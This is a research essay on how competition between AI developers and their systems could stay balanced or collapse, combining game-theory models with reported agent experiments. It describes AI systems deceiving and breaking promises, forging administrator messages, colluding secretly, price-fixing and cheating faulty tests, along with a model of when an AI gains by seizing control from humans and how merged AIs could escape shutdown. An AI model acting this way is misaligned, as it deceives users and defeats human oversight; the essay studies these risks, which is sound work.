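Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models the same problem as a sequence of moves without enforceable agreements. He finds that systems of two to five countries can be stable even when one country's gain is always another's loss. Systems of three are the most stable by his definition. Among the distributions of power that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal.

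Wagner explains how a country attacked by two others can survive. One attacker may meet no resistance and absorb the victim's resources faster than its partner does. If that attacker is about to become too strong, its partner has reason to change sides. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly the faster attacker absorbs resources and how long the partner takes to redirect its forces.

Suppose an AI attacker captures 1 per cent of the world's chips every hour from a victim that has 25 per cent. If the attacker's partner turns against it after 10 hours, the victim keeps 15 per cent. If the partner's AI must wait two days for human approval, the victim loses all its chips before the partner acts. Making both the attack and the partner's response ten times faster would not change these outcomes, so fast copying is dangerous here mainly when attacks speed up and political decisions do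 not.

### Pillage games

*Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist James Jordan, models a harsher world in which any coalition can rob any weaker one, with certainty and at no cost. In one version, a coalition's strength is its total wealth. An AI developer might be in a similar position if its strength depended mainly on its chips.

Almost no distribution of wealth is safe, if "safe" means that nobody is strong enough to gain by robbery. In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, Jordan (2003) studied a closely related game and found that a distribution is safe only if one player owns everything or two players own half each. But some possible robberies would be foolish, because the robber's accomplice or a bystander would be the next victim.

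Jordan therefore also uses a less strict test, the stable set of distributions. No robbery leads from one distribution in the set to another, and from any distribution outside it, some robbery leads to one inside. When wealth is power, exactly one set meets both conditions. As Jung (2008) explains in *Spatial Pillage Game*, it contains every distribution in which each player's share is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or zero.

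An equal three-way split is therefore unstable. Any two players hold two thirds between them, so they can rob the third player and split everything equally. Each then has half and neither can rob the other, so both can join in safely.

A split of one half, one quarter and one quarter among three players is stable. The two smaller players together can only match the leader, and neither can rob the other. If one of them stood by, the leader could rob the other, giving it three quarters, and then take the last quarter. Jung points out that the bystander can foresee this and will help the victim, and together they are just strong enough to stop the leader. The leader could offer one of them part of the loot, but if it keeps anything for itself, it ends up with more than half and can then rob its partner.

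An equal split among four players is also stable. Three players could rob the fourth, but if all three gained, two of them could then rob the other, and none can be sure of being in that pair. A split of 50, 30 and 20 is unstable because the second player can rob the third and draw level with the leader, and the leader has no reason to intervene.

Real rivals will never have shares of exactly a half or a quarter. The models require such exact shares for stability because they assume that the slightly stronger side always wins, and without losses. If an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's strength, a leader could not rob two united rivals until it had more than 60 per cent of the total. If an attacker needed more than twice the defender's strength, even three equal rivals would be safe, since two of them together could not rob the third. A defensive advantage therefore makes a range of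 distributions stable, so a balance can survive some unequal growth.

Jordan also assumes that players contribute equally to a coalition, apart from their wealth. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (*Asymmetric majority pillage games*, 2023) drop this assumption and find that with three players there is sometimes no stable set. Developers whose models differ in quality would be unequal in this way, since the same number of chips would give them different amounts of power.

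Jung examines whether distance changes the result of Jordan's game. Players live in regions, can travel to any other region in one move, and can combine only when they are in the same place. Distance then protects some very unequal distributions, because a leader with 70 per cent can rob only one region at a time. Jung considers these distributions implausible, since the leader will eventually rob everyone. Once players can foresee this, the stable shares are the same as in Jordan's game. Although one-move travel describes armies poorly, it describes an AI system fairly well if chips are already available at the destination.

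### Allies who expect betrayal

In 2008 the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published a model of ruling groups in which the stronger side always wins and removes the losers from power. As in Jordan's game, fear of what happens next can hold a group together. Polborn and Polborn give an example in which four members with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3 all stay in power. The three weaker members could remove the strongest, by 21 to 20, but the member with 11 would then remove the other two. If anyone helped the strongest remove another member, the strongest would then outweigh all the others left combined.

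Near-equal thirds, such as 35, 33 and 32, are stable in the 2008 model but unstable in Jordan's. Jordan's robbers can divide the loot so that they end up equal. In the 2008 model, power belongs to the person and cannot be divided, so the weaker partner stays weaker and expects to be removed. Skilled staff, secret methods and a government's protection are much harder to divide than chips, and the more that power depends on them, the more an accomplice has to fear being removed.

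Polborn and Polborn treat the outcome of a fight as uncertain, using the formula Hirshleifer used, in which the stronger side wins more reliably when the exponent m is higher. Their model has three players, who can attack alone or in pairs. They find that three-way balances are rarely stable, since stability requires large differences in power between all three players and a middling value of m. Once a fight starts, one player usually ends up with everything, because two survivors will fight each other unless m is exactly 1.

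The table applies their formula to players who hold 25, 35 and 40 per cent of the power. It gives the percentage of the prize that each can expect, allowing for the later fight between the winners.

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Two strongest attack the weakest, m = 2 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| Two weakest attack the strongest, m = 2 | 23.4 | 45.8 | 30.8 |
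| Two strongest attack the weakest, m = 5 | 0.4 | 33.8 | 65.8 |
| Two weakest attack the strongest, m = 5 | 13.9 | 74.5 | 11.6 |

When m is 2, the two strongest players both gain by attacking the weakest, even though they know they will then fight each other. The middle player has a 43 per cent chance of winning that second fight, which makes joining the attack worthwhile. When m is 5, its chance is only 34 per cent, so it would refuse to join.

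That does not bring peace, because the middle player can attack the strongest without anyone's consent. The weakest would have preferred peace, but it now has to choose between joining the attack (worth 13.9), staying out (11.1) and helping the strongest (8.3). It joins, and the middle player has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with everything. A small lead can therefore be a disadvantage, because the strongest of three rivals is the one the others can most easily unite against. The alliance that defeats it may still leave a single power.

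In Polborn and Polborn's model, players cannot pay each other not to attack, and each player compares an attack with lasting peace rather than with the risk of being attacked later. AI developers could make such payments. They would also have to consider changes in relative power, which the model holds constant.

### Why a rising power's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer. James Fearon argued in 1995 that such a bargain can still collapse because of a commitment problem, in which a side cannot credibly promise to keep it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces the collapse to large and rapid shifts in power. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that with three bargainers, there may be no agreement that all of them prefer to war.

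Suppose two sides must divide a prize worth 100, and one of them is declining. If they fight now, the declining side wins with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the declining side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to its rival. Any split that gives the declining side between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose the declining side has to wait for its share until its chance of winning has dropped to 0.2. By then its rival can get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so the rival need not concede more than 30. The rival may sincerely promise 50 today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise later. The declining side can see this, so it fights now. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* argues that states face the same problem, because both sides would like a guarantee but know it would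 be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

The example also shows how big a shift in power has to be to break the rival's promise. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from p to q, fighting now is worth 100p − 10 to it, and the most its rival would concede later is 100q + 10. The promise fails if p − q is greater than 0.2, which means the declining side's expected loss is greater than the combined cost of the war. If war cost each side 40 instead of 10, even a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 would not be enough. Very destructive weapons can therefore make a rising rival's promises more believable.

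A slow decline is less dangerous than a fast one. If the declining side's chance of winning falls by 4 percentage points a year, it loses little by waiting a year, and its rival can offset that loss with a yearly payment. Suppose each side's chance equals its share of the total forces. For the declining side's chance to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, the ratio of the rising side's forces to its own must grow 2.25-fold. This takes 14 months if that ratio doubles every year, which leaves time for negotiation, but five weeks if it doubles every month.

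Fast relocation makes a shift in power harder to see. An army gathering at a border is visible for weeks, but a datacenter looks much the same from outside whether its instances are answering customers or preparing an attack, and its owner can switch them in minutes. A rival therefore has to judge what the other side could do at short notice rather than what it is doing. Secret growth also removes a reason for restraint, because a developer may decide not to start a build-up if it expects rivals to notice and attack before it is finished.

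Powell finds the same mechanism behind wars in which each side fears a first strike. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 75 per cent chance of winning if they strike first. With the same prize and costs, striking first is worth 65 to each. A bargain would have to give each at least 65, but there is only 100 to share. In this example, no peaceful split is safe once the first to strike has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning.

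Concessions can also cause trouble. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) examines cases in which the object being bargained over, such as territory, makes its new owner stronger in the next negotiation. Chips and model weights have the same effect. A leader that hands over chips to calm its rivals becomes easier to threaten next time. A follower that gives them up to avoid an attack may only face the next demand sooner.

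Alliances are complicated by a commitment problem. An alliance against a leader has to act before the leader holds more than half of the total power, so any war it fights must be preventive. The leader would like to promise not to abuse its future power, but its rivals have no reason to believe it, so it might hide its growth or attack before they unite. The leader could address this by giving up some of its power in advance. Polborn and Polborn mention a 2019 extension of the Acemoglu model in which players destroy part of their own power to become credible allies. A developer could do something similar by dismantling chips under inspection, if its rivals could be sure that it was not hiding others.

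### Binding agreements and mergers

AI systems might solve the commitment problem in ways that states cannot. Two systems that could inspect each other's code, or bind themselves to a deal, might not need to fight. The Lag-Attack-Defence model does not include bargains.

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining their utility functions, which are formulas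 that score outcomes by how much a system wants them.

People who discuss the idea have sketched how it could work:

1. The two AIs negotiate the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither is ever exposed to a large betrayal.
4. Both of the original AIs shut down.

In the example of the prize worth 100, the joint AI could reserve 60 for the declining side's goals and 40 for its rival's. Both would get more than the 50 and 30 they could expect from fighting. The rival couldn't later break the promise, because it would no longer exist as a separate power.

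Without enforcement, a bargain can leave the weaker side worse off than no bargain. Suppose A would conquer B with probability 0.9 in a war that would badly damage both. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over unless it comes up ten. But if nothing binds A to the result, it can still go to war after losing the roll. This raises B's chance of losing everything from 90 to 99 per cent, so B should refuse to roll.

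Much could go wrong at each step of a merger. The AIs first have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each can try to get a bigger share by threatening to walk away or do damage. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to tell hard bargaining from extortion. A merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the two utility functions may also fail to produce the intended split. If both goals have equal weight, but each chip does twice as much for A's goal as for B's, the merged AI gets the highest score by spending every chip on A's. To prevent this, the parties would have to specify the division of resources in the deal.

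Rivals would also struggle to inspect each other's goals. A present-day model's goals are spread over billions of learned numbers, possibly mixed up with everything else it has learned, rather than written in a formula that a rival could read. Supporters of merging reply that AIs with goals that are easier to isolate might outcompete the others because they can cooperate more easily. Even then, an AI could show its rival one set of weights and run another, and the skills it needs to prove that it is trustworthy may also let it fake the proof.

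Fast copying makes the last step especially hard to check, because an AI that appears to have shut down for good could have hidden a copy of its weights on any storage device. But a hidden copy can do little without many chips, which are much harder to conceal. A workable agreement would therefore control the chips and accept that old copies may survive. It would be weakest where a few chips are enough to do serious damage.

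It is also unclear when AIs will be able to do any of this. Current models cannot merge in Dai's sense, and AIs' ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. A race between developers could end before AI systems can make agreements they trust.

Human owners would also have to consent, unless the AIs escaped their control. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or that answers to different people. Suppose American and Chinese systems wanted to merge, and each government could switch off its own. If either government could switch off the merged AI, it could cancel the deal whenever its position improved. Dai concludes that a method for keeping AI safe must also preserve its ability to coordinate, or the AI may lose to rivals that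 can coordinate. In this example, though, a merger that neither government could cancel would require both to give up the power to switch off the AI.

Binding agreements could even make a balance less stable. Wagner found this for states, whose independence often depends on their potential attackers' inability to trust each other. The distribution of one half, one quarter and one quarter survives only because the leader cannot credibly promise to spare an accomplice. If it could, the two would take the last quarter together and might end up with 5/8 and 3/8. An AI that can bind itself is a better partner in both a general peace and a conspiracy. Which of these happens depends partly on how hard it would be to eliminate the party left out. If seizing that party's chips would use up more resources than the chips are worth, the others are better off including it in the agreement.

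### Whether a merger keeps several powers, and what happens to people

A complete merger ends the multipolar outcome and creates a singleton with goals that its founders negotiated. A treaty between AIs preserves several independent powers if each member can still leave and take its chips. Either might satisfy someone who wants several sets of goals to survive. But if having several powers is valuable because they can correct each other's mistakes, a merger loses that benefit, and a flaw in the joint AI's design could last as long as the AI does.

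Whether humans are parties to the deal matters to them. Hanson has argued that humans could live comfortably on their investments among far more capable machines, as pensioners do in a foreign country, if the machines kept the peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves. The machines would then have their own reasons to protect property rights. Dai replies that AIs that had merged their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no such reason to keep the laws that protect humans.

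Competition between AIs might not protect people even without a merger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI that earns a reward r in each period but may be shut down by humans. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, and the AI values each period's reward 1 per cent less than the last, obedience is worth about 50r. Seizing control is worth 99r minus whatever the AI loses in the attempt, so it is the better choice if that loss is below about 49r. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. He proves nothing about several AIs, but his arithmetic shows why two of them might cooperate against humans, as in Cotra's example of the American and Chinese militaries. If a takeover meant giving up 60r, neither AI would attempt it alone, but if they could split the loss equally, each would give up 30r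 and both would do better than by obeying.

The outlook is better if some of the AIs care about people. Suppose one AI in ten does, and all ten are equally powerful. If a single winner emerged at random, people would have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If all ten merged instead, human interests would be certain to get a tenth of the resources, which could be more than enough for everyone alive today to live well. But the other nine could exclude that AI from the deal and take its share, unless it could deter them. Developers also use similar training methods, so they may succeed or fail together, and all ten AIs might care about people or none might.

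## Experiments with AI agents as rivals and allies

The models of alliances and bargains assume players who work out their own interests and act on them. Researchers can check how actual language models behave by giving each one a country or a business to run and letting them compete. These experiments measure how current models tend to act under particular instructions. They are weak evidence about the strategy of far stronger systems, because a model in a game has nothing real to lose and cannot use its winnings to buy chips or fund research that would make it more capable. The games therefore mostly lack the compounding that might let a real leader widen its lead.

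### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest of these studies, tested five language models of the time in simulations of eight invented nations. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Because a single model played all eight nations in any given run, the study could not show how different systems would treat each other. It also did not measure whether a leader emerged or allies kept their word.

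In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models from three developers, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear-armed states in 21 crisis games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do but could then act differently.

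| Model | Games with no deadline (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

A side that was ahead usually kept pushing instead of consolidating its gains. The instructions encouraged this. In one scenario they told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage.

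Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, but over more than 300 turns no model chose any of them, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats, demonstrations and strikes. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

Each game had only two states, so the weaker one had nobody to ally with. A lasting balance could not count as a success either, because if there was no knockout, the side ahead at the end won. The game closest to a balance was GPT-5.2 against itself. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling for 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. Claude's game against itself ended in a knockout on turn 7.

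The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time, though Gemini's matched only 50 per cent of the time. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents had a record of this but did not adjust.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It was so restrained in open-ended games that opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost all of them despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. But it escalated sharply when it faced certain defeat at a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. If real systems behaved like this, the leading system would be in most danger just before it won.

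Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. There were also few games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games, which would happen one time in eight if each game were a coin toss.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Shrivastava and colleagues, found that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, also changes the decisions that models make. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, the language used in all of Payne's games.

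### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy adds the third parties that Payne's crises lack. Seven powers compete for Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their orders at the same time. Their agreements are not binding. Each captured supply centre supports another army or fleet, so gains make a player stronger.

Language models have only recently been able to play Diplomacy. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that only three of the models it tested could finish a minimal version of the game. A few months later, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got much smaller models through full games, largely by describing the board better. They had each test model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model with 24 billion parameters.

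For almost every model that played France, relations with the other powers worsened as France grew. Balance-of-power theory predicts this reaction, but worse relations with the leader do not amount to an alliance against it. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when its army was large, and this may have held it back. It scored about the same as the Chinese model Kimi-K2 when negotiation was allowed, but did clearly better when it was not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends.

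They also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. The share of broken promises ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2.

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's units | 66–76% |

The models mostly kept the promises that required them to do nothing, but an alliance against a leader needs its members to act. Some of the broken promises may be due to incompetence, since the count includes failures to act and the models often wrote support orders that the game rejected as invalid.

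Without special instructions, the models were passive. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 59 per cent of the time. Duffy and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in stages, until it described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards", and the figure fell to 24 per cent. The same prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 out of 10 games to 9. So whether a leader pressed its advantage depended heavily on a few paragraphs of instructions, which any owner could change.

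A weak power can sometimes talk its way out of isolation. In a separate test, all the other powers began as enemies of Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win some of them over. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time and a forged command from an administrator 31 per cent. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, and stronger models might resist better. If they do not, a leader could use forged messages to break up an alliance against it.

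### Competition for money and resources

Business simulations more closely resemble how developers compete now, because the models can grow without destroying anyone. In the summer of 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

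Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. It also broke 11 truces over six runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Three models are too few to tell whether breaking truces raised earnings, and a model that enters more truces has more to break. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might be illegal but later proposed similar schemes anyway. Because these pacts were aimed at customers, they show that rival models will strike deals, but not that the weaker ones will unite against the strongest.

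In an earlier round, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the leader tried to make its position permanent. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to initiate price-fixing in that round, which also included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Fable 5 recognised that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with a real business.

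Some models settle for limited gains, at least in a very simple world. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed up to 60 agents on a grid where they gathered energy and could share it or attack each other. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they settled down, while GPT-4o agents in the same position kept exploring.

In a longer experiment, the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four worlds each had agents from a single developer, and the fifth had a mixture. Euronews (2026) reports that the rules banned theft, violence, deception and hoarding, and that agents could die by running out of energy or by a council vote. The vote let agents join together against one of their own. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude world remained stable and free of crime, while the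 agents in the Grok world committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days.

The mixed world bears most directly on rivalry between developers. An Emergence researcher told the Indian magazine Shaastra that one agent's crime tended to lead to more crimes, and that Claude agents, which were honest among themselves, behaved differently in the mixed world. Each world was run only once, so chance could account for much of this. Still, it is a reason not to rely on separate tests of each system to predict how rival systems will get along.

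When AI agents share a resource that can run out, they tend to deplete it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable stock. Such simulations generally gave every agent the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version in which a dominant agent moves last, after seeing how much the others took, and can take whatever remains.

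### Cooperation and collusion across developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In games of this kind, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent.

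These two figures are not strictly comparable because the models faced different kinds of opponents. Sixteen mostly cheap models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. But this difference cannot explain most of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

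The last of the ten rounds is the most relevant to a race for AGI, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. A developer about to move beyond its rivals' reach is in a similar position to a player in the last round. This is the commitment problem in a new form, because years of good behaviour by a system like Gemini 3 Pro would be little guide to what it would do then.

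A model's record of cooperation may not carry over to its next version. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over successive versions. Since swapping models takes minutes, a rival might be dealing with a very different system before it notices the change.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tend to cooperate when the prompt describes a game that has several rounds and lets both sides gain. The results varied with the prompt and the model.

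Rivals can also conspire against other competitors. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a secret alliance with one of the other players in a four-player game. The alliance came with either a private channel or secret strategic hints. They told the models that this was unfair to the remaining players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused.

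The refusals depended on how the channel and hints were described. When Zeng and Rudzicz left out the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. The instruction to win mattered more for GPT-4.1. Without that instruction, the model accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models accepted or refused as before.

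The models would choose partners from other developers. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it picked Claude 97 per cent of the time, and almost none of those alliances formed because Claude refused. One refusal can therefore block a two-party conspiracy, unless the initiator asks another model. Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small open-weight models to test what happens after an alliance forms. The allies coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead in points.

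*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether AI agents would collude without being prompted to. It gave pairs of agents a secret channel while they worked on a task with others. The pair gained some advantage from the channel with 11 of 19 models, and with 15 of 19 when the prompt encouraged collusion. The first result is weak evidence, since about half the models would show some gain by luck if the channel had no effect. When they weren't prompted to collude, larger models tended to do so less than smaller ones.

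### Whether separate agents stay independent

Even without a secret agreement, agents may act alike because they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

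Working alone, 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Cheating rose to 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
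|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated far more often here than it did alone, even with no cheat to copy. Vaid traced a similar jump in another experiment to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

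Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record carried no verdict on the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. All of them ran the same model with identical weights, but their behaviour depended heavily on what each had read.

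Most of these experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and all made the agents teammates, so they bear more on whether one owner's copies stay reliable than on whether rival systems would drift together. Some of the influence did cross between developers, since two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold for all Claude models, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

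The danger to a balance between powers is that many systems could change their behaviour at once. If several developers' agents work from the same code libraries and shared records, one accepted violation could reach all of them, and a rival counting on them to act independently would be wrong. In Vaid's tests, though, the effect was short-lived. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time within the same conversation, against 32 per cent for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. An owner that noticed the problem could remove most of it by restarting its agents.

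## Observed competition between AI developers

The leading AI companies have so far drawn closer together, rather than further apart as they would if small leads already grew by themselves. For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival clearly matched it. Since then the lead has changed hands repeatedly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Google had the best public model in late November 2025 and OpenAI had it in late April 2026.

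By June 2026 Anthropic was ahead on a different composite score, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Highest score | Highest score from another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), about 60 | 5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 59 | 2 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Grok 4.6 (xAI), 61 | 5 |
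| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | 1 |

Scores from different dates are not directly comparable because the tests change. Claude Fable 5 scored 65 in June, 60 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026) and 62 in September (Artificial Analysis). The gaps between models are a better guide, and they show no trend over these five months.

In October, Google's best model scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points behind the leader. But five companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each had the top model on at least one of the index's nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A single release can also close a large gap. On Epoch's index, Google DeepMind went from seven months behind the frontier to slightly ahead of its trend line during May 2024.

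Public releases are an imperfect guide to who is ahead. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable. A developer does its research with its internal models, so those matter most for whether a lead compounds. If one company holds its models back for longer than the others, scores for public models understate its lead.

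### American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 mostly fall in the lower half of that range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were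 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has probably grown again since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. On the Artificial Analysis index, the American lead grew from 12 points in October to 18 in November.

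Other measures suggest there is hardly any gap. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent. In May 2023 the lead was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report as saying that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch's finding that the frontier has always been American.

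The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models show how (scores in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
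| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On the first two tests, all three models score so close to the maximum that no large gap is possible. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps its questions private, so developers cannot train for it. Artificial Analysis saw a similar effect in October, when it revised its index to give tests with private questions or answers 60 per cent of the weight. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model, also the best Chinese model, rose from 3 points to 12. The new tests differed in other ways too, so privacy may not be the whole reason.

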